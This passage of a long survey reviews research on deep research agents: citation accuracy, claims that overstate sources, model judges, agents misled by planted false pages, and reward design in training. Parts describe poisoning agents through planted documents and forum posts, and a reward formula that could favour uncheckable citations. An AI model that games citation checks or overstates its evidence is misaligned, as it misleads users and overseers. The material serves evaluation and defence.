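Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points between the shortest and longest searches. More than 92% of the links still worked at every limit, and more than 92% of the cited pages were relevant.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. This fits Opus 4.6, which declined gradually, better than GPT-5.4. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, when it could have read only a few pages. Another possibility is that agents limited to two calls make simple claims they can copy from a page, while agents allowed more calls learn more and attempt harder claims. The results tables give no sample sizes or margins of error. A fairer test would have agents with different search limits write about the same list of claims.

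### What about claims without citations?

An agent can write mostly accurate reports and still give readers almost no sources to check them against. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open systems on the 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. Tongyi Deep Research scored 55 for factuality but 1 for citations. Smolagents, an open agent framework running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 5 for citations. Both citation scores were low because the systems rarely linked claims to sources.

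Recent models can cite almost everything when the task requires it, so the model alone doesn't seem to be the problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models backed their claims in medical answers with exact quotations. Under the strictest rule for matching a citation to a claim, coverage was 97.9% for Claude Opus 5, 99.8% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, coverage was 47.7% under the strictest rule and 86.3% under the loosest.

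Ordinary chatbots also use sources without crediting them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some claims came from search results that the answers didn't cite. Claims with no basis in the search results probably came from the models' memory and were often inaccurate.

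To check a whole report, a grader has to deal with sentences that depend on an earlier citation. Suppose a report cites the archive page for the bridge's opening in May 1932, then adds, "By then it had stood finished for six months." The second sentence has no link, but it relies on the first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, handle this by letting a sentence inherit citations:

V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) ∪ C(sₖ) for every earlier sentence sₖ that sᵢ depends on

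C is the set of sources a sentence cites directly, and V is the set the grader checks. Han and colleagues used this method on reports for 50 tasks in 13 subjects. Their "information integrity" score, out of 10, combines the accuracy of claims with the validity, quality and variety of references. GPT-5 scored 2.18 in its fast mode without search, 6.42 with reasoning and web search, and 7.64 as a deep research agent. The other deep research agents, including those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 6.79 and 7.57.

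However, the deep research version scored lower than GPT-5 with reasoning and ordinary search, both for answering the full request (6.26 against 7.88) and for sound calculations and arguments (7.11 against 8.26). Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of retrieved material can make a report stray from the original question.

### Claims that are stronger than their sources

A claim can have some support and still overstate what the sources found. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For example, an agent might read that a treatment helped in two trials and failed in a third, then write that it works. A grader that compares the claim with only one of the successful trials could accept it.

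Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and sends two agents through all the documents the report cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other looks for exceptions, limits and contradictions. The system groups the evidence by topic, and a model judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results for the largest of their four sets of questions, with at least 400 claims per system:

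| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Even models released in 2026 often overstated their evidence, though severe cases were uncommon for the GPT and Claude models. QUEST overstated more than half of its conclusions despite keeping an evidence record, but it runs on a different model from the others, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the record had.

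The threshold may be strict, because most research papers list their own limitations and any short conclusion has to leave something out. An agent looking for exceptions will nearly always find some, so the severe cases are better evidence that reports mislead readers.

Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference. They suspect that agents overstate claims when they don't read their sources properly. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and smoothed less than every other system except Sol, so skipping pages can't be the main reason systems differ.

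### How far can the graders be trusted?

Nearly all of these figures depend on model judges. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges using the grading system from Onweller and colleagues' study. They created a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. Six models and a human reviewer then labelled 624 claim-source pairs.

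The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest kinds of planted error and nearly all of the most obvious. They were worse at recognising citations that did support their claims: GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

Strict judges could make agents look worse than they are. If a share s of citations are sound, and the judge rejects a share m of the sound ones and accepts a share f of the bad ones, the published score will be:

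score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If 70% of an agent's citations are sound, and the judge rejects 30% of the sound ones and accepts 5% of the bad ones, the agent would score only 50.5%. Such judging errors may explain some of the low scores in Onweller and colleagues' study, but the size of the effect is unknown. Leung and colleagues used a single report full of deliberate traps, and judges may behave differently on ordinary reports.

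More expensive judges weren't clearly better at deciding whether a source supported a claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, but the differences among all eight judges were within the margin of error. The labels were also hard to settle. When the six labelling models disagreed about support, each model matched the human reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

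Other studies found similar problems with judges. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 100 decisions about support and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. In *DRACO*, the same set of answers from Perplexity's best system scored 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2.

All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, so rankings seem more reliable than absolute scores. But the judges disagreed further down the list. Gemini 3 Pro scored OpenAI Deep Research (o3) five points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Sonnet 4.5 scored it nine points below.

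### Correcting the answer key

Tests of model judges usually treat human labels as correct. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate those labels are. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on questions from their own fields. The specialists had to compare each claim with any source it cited and with the wider scientific literature. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. About four fifths of these contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification.

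The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored about 80%, so the specialists must have accepted many claims that were wrong. Checking one claim can take hours, and errors may be easy to miss in plausible, fluent text.

Huang and colleagues therefore let fact-checking agents challenge the labels, using a method they call audit-then-score:

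1. An agent checks each claim in the benchmark.
2. If it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasons for the existing label and keeps whichever case is stronger.
4. The benchmark adopts any accepted changes, and only then does the agent receive its score.

Suppose the benchmark lists "The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931" as supported because its annotator read only the newspaper. On an ordinary benchmark, an agent that found the archive page and correctly rejected that label would lose a point. With audit-then-score, the agent can submit the page and have the label corrected.

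The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger agent each time:

| Round | Agent that challenged the labels | Accuracy of labels on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% |

A breakdown that matches the first round suggests that the specialists and the agent caught different mistakes. The agent alone was right about 73% of the time. Its arguments led the specialists to correct 22.4% of the labels and to change another 2.8% from right to wrong. The specialists rejected the agent's wrong verdict on another 13.3%. They didn't correct any mistakes that the agent had also made, so a second look without better evidence apparently didn't help.

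The audits took about a third of the specialists' total time, because the specialists had to review only disputed claims. The number needing review fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the final round.

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, an agent that searches for documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. Using GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of claims. The best general research agent they tested reached 69.1%, and four older fact-checking systems reached 52.5% to 58.5%. Some of DeepFact-Eval's lead could come from helping create the benchmark, since auditors had accepted its arguments in two of the three rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to an agent's way of reasoning, and they plan further expert reviews.

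Checking claims one at a time cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking them in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. In Han and colleagues' own tests, however, checking 20 claims together cut the cost from $0.083 to $0.015 per claim with almost no loss of accuracy.

The final labels can also be used to estimate how often research agents are wrong, including in claims without citations. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in DeepFact's test set were contradicted or inconclusive. Huang and colleagues chose important claims that seemed likely to contain errors, so the rate across whole reports is probably lower.

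## What do agents do when sources conflict, mislead or are missing?

An accurate citation can still repeat its source's mistake. *DRNoise* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often research agents accept a false page when they could have found the records that refute it.

### One false page among true records

Each of the benchmark's 100 questions has one correct answer, and no single document states it. In one question, an agent has to name the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. To do this, it has to match vendor codes to company names, look up when the certifications expire and compare scheduled delivery times with actual ones. The answer is Brindle Components, and an agent can also reach it through a second set of records, from the accounts department and the factory gate.

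Agents attempt each question under a clean and a noisy condition. In the clean condition, they search the true records, mixed in with a large collection of other documents. The noisy condition adds one page with a wrong answer and changes nothing else, so a large fall in accuracy must come from that page. For the supplier question, the page is a trade publication's review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both of the question's requirements. It looks like ordinary business writing and contains no instructions for the agent.

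These are averages over three runs, all with the same simple search agent:

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with the false page | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

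Qwen3-32B's score fell the least, but only because it had few right answers to begin with. The score of another agent, MiroFlow, also fell sharply with GPT-5.4, from 70% to 22%.

The agents failed even though the truth was within reach. In a closer look at GPT-5.4, every noisy run retrieved both the false page and at least one true record. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. *DRNoise* calls this pattern "verification inertia", in which an agent finds a page that looks like an answer and doesn't check it properly against the records.

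A simple model shows how costly early stopping can be. Suppose an agent needs *m* more searches to refute the false page, and before each one there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the page's answer. Then:

probability of a false answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 4, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time, even if it always answers correctly after completing all four searches. Raising its search limit wouldn't help, because it already leaves some searches unused.

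Other runs failed even though the agent had found the evidence it needed. In one, the agent had learned by its seventh search that Palisade Coatings had a current certification and three on-time deliveries, and that a delivery from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The record of the late delivery came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining.

Several changes to the test helped GPT-5.4, which had answered 12 of the 100 noisy questions correctly in the run used for comparison:

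| Change | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 |
| Instruction to cite at least two underlying records | 64 |
| Instruction to check summaries against underlying records | 67 |
| A page stating the true answer, in place of one set of records | 63 |
| All the true records in the prompt, along with the false page | 91 |

The last row shows that the model can usually work out the truth when it has all the records. The two specific instructions also worked well, but they told the model what kind of page to distrust, which a real user wouldn't know in advance.

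Agents in this benchmark have to piece the correct answer together from scattered evidence, while the false answer is stated plainly. For many everyday questions, the correct answer appears plainly on dozens of pages, so one false page should do less damage. The test is closer to work such as due diligence, where the truth may be spread across filings and logs. The benchmark also doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

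### False conclusions in long reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran a similar test on report writing. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to what two open agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, and ran each agent on three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, so a report could mention or refute it without failing.

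No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document. Adding more raised the share only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five.

Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the document before starting research, 44.2% when they received it partway through, and 85.5% when they received it just before writing. An agent that receives the document early can still find better evidence, but at the end it would have to doubt the claim without searching further.

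A document's appearance also affected how persuasive it was. Documents written like research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. *DRNoise* found a similar effect when it presented the same false answer in different kinds of document. An anonymous forum post changed 54% of GPT-5.4's right answers, a trade review 84% and an official audit report 83%. Agents seem to discount sources that look unreliable, but not by enough.

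Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate was 8% when the three documents came from institutions with little authority. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents through Gemini's interface for local sources, so Gemini may have treated them differently from pages it found on its own.

The three models behind the two open agents could all recognise these documents as misleading when asked to verify them. Zhu and colleagues had kept a document only if five models with search tools, including these three, each judged it misleading. Yet the same three models often accepted the documents' conclusions during research.

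Verification helped only partly. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing it to verify evidence during research lowered this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%, and one model did worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same documents, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

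*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* suggests another reason why agents may miss a correction. The study grouped similar passages and checked which groups each of six research agents used. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. If several websites repeat an error and one page corrects it, an agent would therefore be more likely to ignore the correction than the error. The agents also made less use of what they found in later searches, even when it was more relevant.

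Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that misleading text on pages open to public contributions, such as forums and wikis, can end up in agents' reports. This means someone can get a false claim to an agent without setting up a website for it.

### When there is nothing to find

Sometimes the right response is to say that no answer exists. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* tests this with 25 unanswerable questions in its benchmark, DeepHalluBench. Each was an answerable question until a detail, such as a date, was changed so that nothing could meet all the conditions. The paper compares the results with those on 25 answerable questions on which other agents had often gone wrong. Each agent had two attempts at every question and got credit if either was right.

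The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the share of all 50 questions that each agent declined to answer:

| Agent | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | At least 16% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | At least 12% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | At least 52% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
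| Qwen | 0% | 72% | At least 48% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | At least 80% |

Salesforce's open agent had the best overall score, 40%, but it got no answers right and earned all its credit by declining questions that had no answer. A program that always replied "no answer" would have scored 50%. Gemini declined some questions, but all of them had answers. The test had only 25 questions with answers and 25 without, so small differences between agents mean little. Still, most of these agents don't seem to have declined for the right reasons.

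An agent may decline an answerable question because it has searched thoroughly and found nothing, which is reasonable to report. Scoring every refusal the same way hides the difference between "I couldn't find it" and "it doesn't exist".

Users can also ask about things that don't exist without realising it. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, tested 16 systems on 296 questions in two languages, some of which rested on a false assumption. These came in three forms:

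- **An invented document:** the user asks for the main arguments of a report that nobody wrote, such as one from Goldman Sachs on quantum encryption in farm irrigation.
- **A one-sided comparison:** the user asks how two companies' annual reports discuss a subject that at most one of them mentions.
- **A missing figure:** the user asks for the same figure from several companies' reports, but some of the reports don't give it.

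Grok Deep Research scored highest on these questions at 46.9%, tied with Qwen3, a model that had no search tool in this test. OpenAI Deep Research scored 13.8% and Gemini Deep Research 5.0%. No system answered any missing-figure question correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that having figures for most of the companies pushes a model to complete the table by inventing the rest.

Models often scored lower when they could search. Qwen3 scored 46.9% without search, 26.5% with it and 4.1% as a deep research agent. GPT-5 fell from 28.6% to 5.0% with search. This may be because a search for an invented report returns real pages on related subjects, which give the model material for a plausible summary. Grok's result shows that search doesn't always have this effect.

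An evidence record could help with missing figures by listing what the agent still has to find. Zhao and colleagues' agent, VeriTrace, does this with its criteria for each concept. But the agent also needs a way to record that it looked in the right place and the figure wasn't there. QUEST would probably mark such a claim uncertain and prompt the agent to keep looking.

A prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes the opposite approach, instructing an agent that checks scientific claims to answer "refute" if a thorough search finds nothing to support the claim. This is sensible for a supposed Goldman Sachs report, which should have left some trace, but riskier for an obscure finding that the search engine may have missed. FEVER's annotators would have chosen "not enough information" in both cases.

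### What does a confidence score add?

QUEST puts every claim with partial or conflicting evidence on the same list. Scoring each claim could show which are nearly settled and which are little more than guesses.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that splits a report into small questions and passes each one to a search model. After every search and every page it reads, the model gives a confidence score, which the paper defines as how consistently and sufficiently the evidence so far supports the current conclusion. The score isn't meant to be the probability that the final answer is right.

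They print an example in which the model looks up the investment principles of Duan Yongping, a Chinese entrepreneur:

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Searches for Duan's principles | 3 |
| Reads a page that lists three principles | 8 |
| Searches for Duan's approach to value investing | 5 |
| Reads a page on buying undervalued assets | 6 |

In this one example, the score doesn't closely follow the evidence. It rises from 3 to 8, although the page as printed contains only one sentence, which had already appeared in the search results. The later fall to 5 is also hard to explain, because the second search found nothing that contradicted the three principles.

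A score helps an agent decide what to check first. The agent could also set a higher threshold for a drug dose than for a restaurant's opening hours, which a fixed set of labels doesn't allow. But the written reason in QUEST's record is still needed, because a middling score doesn't show whether good sources disagree or there is little evidence.

Researchers can also test whether scores match accuracy. If they do, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

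ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 50% confidence and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, and each group holds half the answers, so the error is 0.15.

On a set of difficult search questions, Yuan and colleagues' model had an error of 0.34, while six other models scored between 0.36 (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 0.53. Their result is only slightly better than Claude's and still far from zero, though they call it notably low. The measure is normalised, so 0.34 may not mean an average gap of exactly 34 points. The test also used benchmark questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the scores work for individual claims in a report.

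In the reports, the agent scored claims backed by numbers or scientific facts higher than claims about philosophy or policy. That seems sensible, but the score measures support, so a precise figure from a bad source would probably get a high score too.

Other researchers ask models to rate their confidence in different things. *DualStake* (2026) has a model rate its certainty after each search and again after it answers, with the same evidence available for the last two ratings. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a prompt for the probability that the agent will eventually solve the task. Suppose an agent has found two conflicting dates for the Ashmere Bridge and is about to open the county archive's page. Its confidence in either date should be low, but its chance of eventually finding the right one may be high. A reader who sees "70% confident"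 beside a claim needs to know whether the number refers to that claim or to the agent's chance of eventually solving the task.

### Would QUEST trust the false page?

QUEST's condenser marks a claim as trusted if a visited page states it directly, explicitly and unambiguously. The trade review in DRNoise states the false answer, Orison Fabrication, in this way, so the condenser would mark that answer as trusted unless it detected a conflict with other evidence. The agent could then use the answer without another search.

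No page states the true answer, that Brindle Components met both conditions. The condenser could treat each piece of evidence, such as Brindle's vendor code and the time of each delivery, as trustworthy, but under a strict reading of the rules it couldn't treat the conclusion that way. The record might then present the false answer as settled and the true one as a few separate facts.

This is an inference from the prompt that Xie and colleagues published. No published study appears to test how QUEST handles misleading documents, and neither *DRNoise* nor Zhu and colleagues tested QUEST.

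The closest evidence comes from WebThinker, which compresses what it reads into a memory of documents. In the runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro that Zhu and colleagues inspected, WebThinker stored misleading evidence early and used it again when writing. A false claim stored in memory can therefore end up in the report, although WebThinker's memory differs from QUEST's three lists.

QUEST might do better than its rules suggest. If the condenser received the vendor list and Orison's delivery records together, it could identify the trade review as wrong and move the claim to the untrusted list. But the condenser might never run. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per noisy run, which returned at most about 11,500 tokens of text (five results per search, up to 512 tokens each). In QUEST's training, the condenser ran at 16,000 tokens, so an agent that stopped this early could answer before it had a record.

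### Does recording a contradiction lead to more checking?

Keeping an evidence record may make contradictions harder for an agent to ignore. QUEST's condenser has to write down a next step for each conflict it finds, and Argus starts a new search to settle a conflict. The agent that chose Rook Machining might have changed its answer if it had been required to record the late delivery as a contradiction before choosing.

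Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, provide some evidence on this. They added a graph of evidence and claims to Open Deep Research, an open agent from the company LangChain. Some links in the graph show that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, while others show, for example, which plans depend on which conclusions. The system uses only the links for support and contradiction to calculate a belief score for every claim:

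belief = σ(β₀ + support − contradiction)

Support and contradiction are sums over these links, where each link contributes its strength multiplied by its source's reliability. β₀ is a starting value, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, for the Ashmere Bridge, the newspaper contributes 0.54 in support of 1931, the heritage page contributes 0.63 against it, and β₀ is 0. The belief score for 1931 is then about 0.48. When a claim has substantial evidence on both sides and a score between 0.4 and 0.6, the system treats it as contested and blocks the agent from accepting it. The agent can search for more evidence or consider another answer.

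The system also blocks some uncontested claims if accepting them seems too risky. If new evidence undermines a conclusion the agent has accepted, the system retracts the conclusion and marks any plans or draft text that relied on it as out of date.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested these parts separately, using GPT-4o. They measured how many accepted conclusions the agent's own later evidence overturned, and how many of the expected findings reached the report on one of their two benchmarks:

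| Version | Accepted conclusions overturned | Expected findings in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Graph only | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| Graph and risk estimates, with no action taken | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Retraction without blocking | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking without retraction | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Full system | 13.1% | 19.6% |

The graph alone changed almost nothing, while blocking cut the number of overturned conclusions by more than half. But all the versions used the same prompts, so the agent in the graph-only version probably never read the graph, whereas QUEST's agent does read its record. The result shows that a log of contradictions doesn't help if nothing acts on it, but not how much it helps to show the log to the agent.

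The first measure also favours the full system somewhat, because it uses the system's own retraction thresholds to determine whether later evidence has overturned a conclusion. The second measure, which doesn't have this problem, improved by only about three points.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own agents, which already saved every search to a file. They added steps that compared sources and merged only the facts that the comparison supported. This raised GPT-5's score on their full benchmark from 10.5% to 13.3%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 10.8% to 11.8%. The agents had the file with and without these steps, so the gain came from how they used the evidence.

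Records of contradictions are least useful when an agent has found only the false page, because there is no contradiction to record. DeepRewind's published formula shows the difficulty. The risk of accepting a claim that isn't contested is:

risk = ⅓ × (narrowing + contradiction + cost of undoing) × (1 − chance of finding a contradiction later)

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the claim if the risk is above 0.35. "Narrowing" measures how far the claim would rule out other explanations. If nothing yet contradicts the claim, the second term is 0 and the sum can be at most 2. If the model also doesn't estimate the chance of finding a contradiction later, the system assumes 0.5, so the risk can't exceed 0.33 and the claim passes. The system can block an uncontradicted claim only if the model estimates that later searches will probably miss any contradiction that exists.

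Even so, the full system did better than the original agent when Abaskohi and colleagues planted misleading or distracting evidence at the start of the research. It avoided accepting the planted position without independent support in 72% to 83% of runs, compared with 38% to 61% for the original agent. They used only GPT-4o and, apart from the original agent, tested only the full system, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from recording contradictions.

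## Can agents be trained to track and cite their evidence?

Developers can prompt or train an agent to keep a record and cite its sources. Published results are better for citing sources than for admitting that evidence is missing, and both depend heavily on what the training rewards.

### How QUEST learns to search and cite

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST on about 8,000 tasks written by language models. For tasks with checkable answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web, collected facts and arranged them into a rubric tree, which splits the requirements for a good answer into parts that can be checked one at a time. GPT-5 then wrote a program that scores answers against the tree and gives partial credit.

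The first stage, mid-training, has two exercises. In one, the model reads a long search history and writes an evidence record with the three lists of claims. In the other, it reads a raw web page and extracts the text relevant to a goal, leaving out menus and advertisements. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers the model learns from, with about 309,000 examples for the first exercise and 1.05 million for the second. By default, GPT-5-mini still does both jobs when the finished agent runs, so any benefit from the training must be indirect. For example, the agent may read its record better or cope better with long, messy text.

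In the second stage, the model imitates successful searches by another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. That agent tried each task five times. If it failed a task with a checkable answer, it tried again with feedback on which requirements it had missed. For these tasks, Xie and colleagues kept only searches that met every requirement. They split each search at every condensation, so that each training example contained only what the agent would have in context at that point. Splitting the searches also saved memory. Although the training searches had at most 100 turns, the finished agent could continue past 200.

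GPT-5-mini added the citations in these examples after the answers were complete, using the search history and the record, so QUEST learns to cite by imitating a different model's citations. Access to the history should make these citations more faithful than ones from a fresh search, but some may still point to a page that wasn't the source of the sentence.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This stage used 269 report-writing tasks and 864 tasks that Tongyi DeepResearch had never solved.

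### What QUEST's reward encourages

The score for each attempt is:

R = 0.75 · s_rubric + 0.25 · s_fact · s_rubric

Here s_rubric measures how well the answer meets the task's requirements, from 0 to 1. To calculate s_fact, GPT-5-mini compares each cited claim with its page and labels the citation supported, unsupported or unknown. s_fact is the share of citations labelled supported, excluding the unknowns, or 0 if the answer has no citations. Because s_rubric multiplies both terms, an answer that fails the task scores low even if its citations are good.

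Suppose an answer has an s_rubric of 0.8 and ten citations, of which six are supported, two are unsupported and two are unknown. Then s_fact is 6/8, or 0.75, and R is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. The table compares this answer with two others that meet the requirements equally well:

| Supported | Unsupported | Unknown | s_fact | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
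| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The reward is higher in the second row, where the two unsupported citations have become uncheckable. The formula could therefore encourage an agent to cite pages the checker can't open, such as those behind paywalls. The third row shows that it could also encourage fewer citations, although some rubrics check for sources and would penalise this. Both effects are inferences from the formula, not observed behaviour.

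A gap of 0.05 looks small, but training compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The advantage, Aᵢ, determines how strongly the model learns from attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. QUEST makes eight attempts per task. If four score 0.75 and four score 0.80, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0.30 and 0.80. When all the attempts do the task equally well, the citation check alone determines which ones the model learns from. Xie and colleagues point out that this check contributes at most 25% of the reward, but that limit does little to reduce its influence in such cases.

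The accuracy of the citation judge therefore matters. GPT-5-mini scores citations during training, but the test of agreement between judges appears to have used Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B instead. Those two judges agreed on 91.8% of 500 pairs of claims and pages. Xie and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between the two judges' overall support rates for different systems, but they compared only three systems, so a correlation that high could easily arise by chance.

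### What each stage of QUEST's training contributed

Training QUEST by imitation alone improved its results on most benchmarks with checkable answers but made its reports worse than the original model's. Adding mid-training before imitation improved the results overall. Reinforcement learning then made the reports substantially better but slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, two benchmarks that Xie and colleagues think depend more on expert reasoning. The experiment added whole training stages, so it doesn't show how much the citation term in the reward helped.

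Xie and colleagues also tried to teach the model to find errors. During mid-training, they showed it a finished answer and asked it to predict what was wrong. They used the rubric to determine the correct response. The gains were marginal. They suspect that the model could catch errors of common sense but not errors of fact, because the exercise gave it no sources. A model reading that the Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931 can't detect that the year is wrong without the archive page. A natural next test would be to repeat the exercise with the relevant pages included.

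### Why reward citations only when the answer is right?

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) uses a reward much like QUEST's. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on how many of the supporting facts the agent has established.

In the question about Salinger's architect, the facts would be who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*, which house the author lived in and who designed it. To get credit for a fact, the agent must name the people or things involved and cite pages that support it. The fact must also connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

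They compared this with rewarding correct answers alone, using a 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned by imitation. These are averages for BrowseComp questions that all three versions solved, each with about ten facts to establish:

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
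| Then rewarded for correct answers and supported facts | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only the answer led the model to support its answers with less evidence. It learned to work from only the last few clues in a question, which often produces the right answer but leaves much of it unverified.

Giving a smaller model credit for supported facts even when its answer was wrong lowered its accuracy on BrowseComp from 17.5% to 13.3%, slightly below the 14.1% that imitation alone achieved. This supports QUEST's choice to multiply the citation score by task success.

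### Argus: rewarding verification that improves the answer

Argus's reward concerns whether checking was worthwhile. Its Navigator, which builds the graph of evidence and claims, writes two answers during training, one from the graph before the verification searches and one from the graph after them. A model judge scores both, and Zhang and colleagues combine the scores:

R = after + 0.5 × (after − before), limited to the range 0 to 1

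| Score before verification | Score after verification | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The final answers are equally good, but the Navigator earns more if its searches improved the answer and less if they made it worse.

The limit weakens this effect. A perfect final answer earns 1 whether the first answer was perfect or worthless, and a final answer that scores 0 always earns 0, so the comparison can matter only when the judge gives partial credit. Zhang and colleagues introduced the comparison so that attempts wouldn't get credit for reaching the right answer without help from verification, yet such an attempt still gets the maximum reward.

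During training, the gap between the scores before and after verification widened, and the Navigator verified more often until the rate levelled off. This suggests that its checks became more useful. Researchers could test whether the comparison caused the improvement by training a second Navigator on the final score alone.

### DeepRubric: writing the question after finding the evidence

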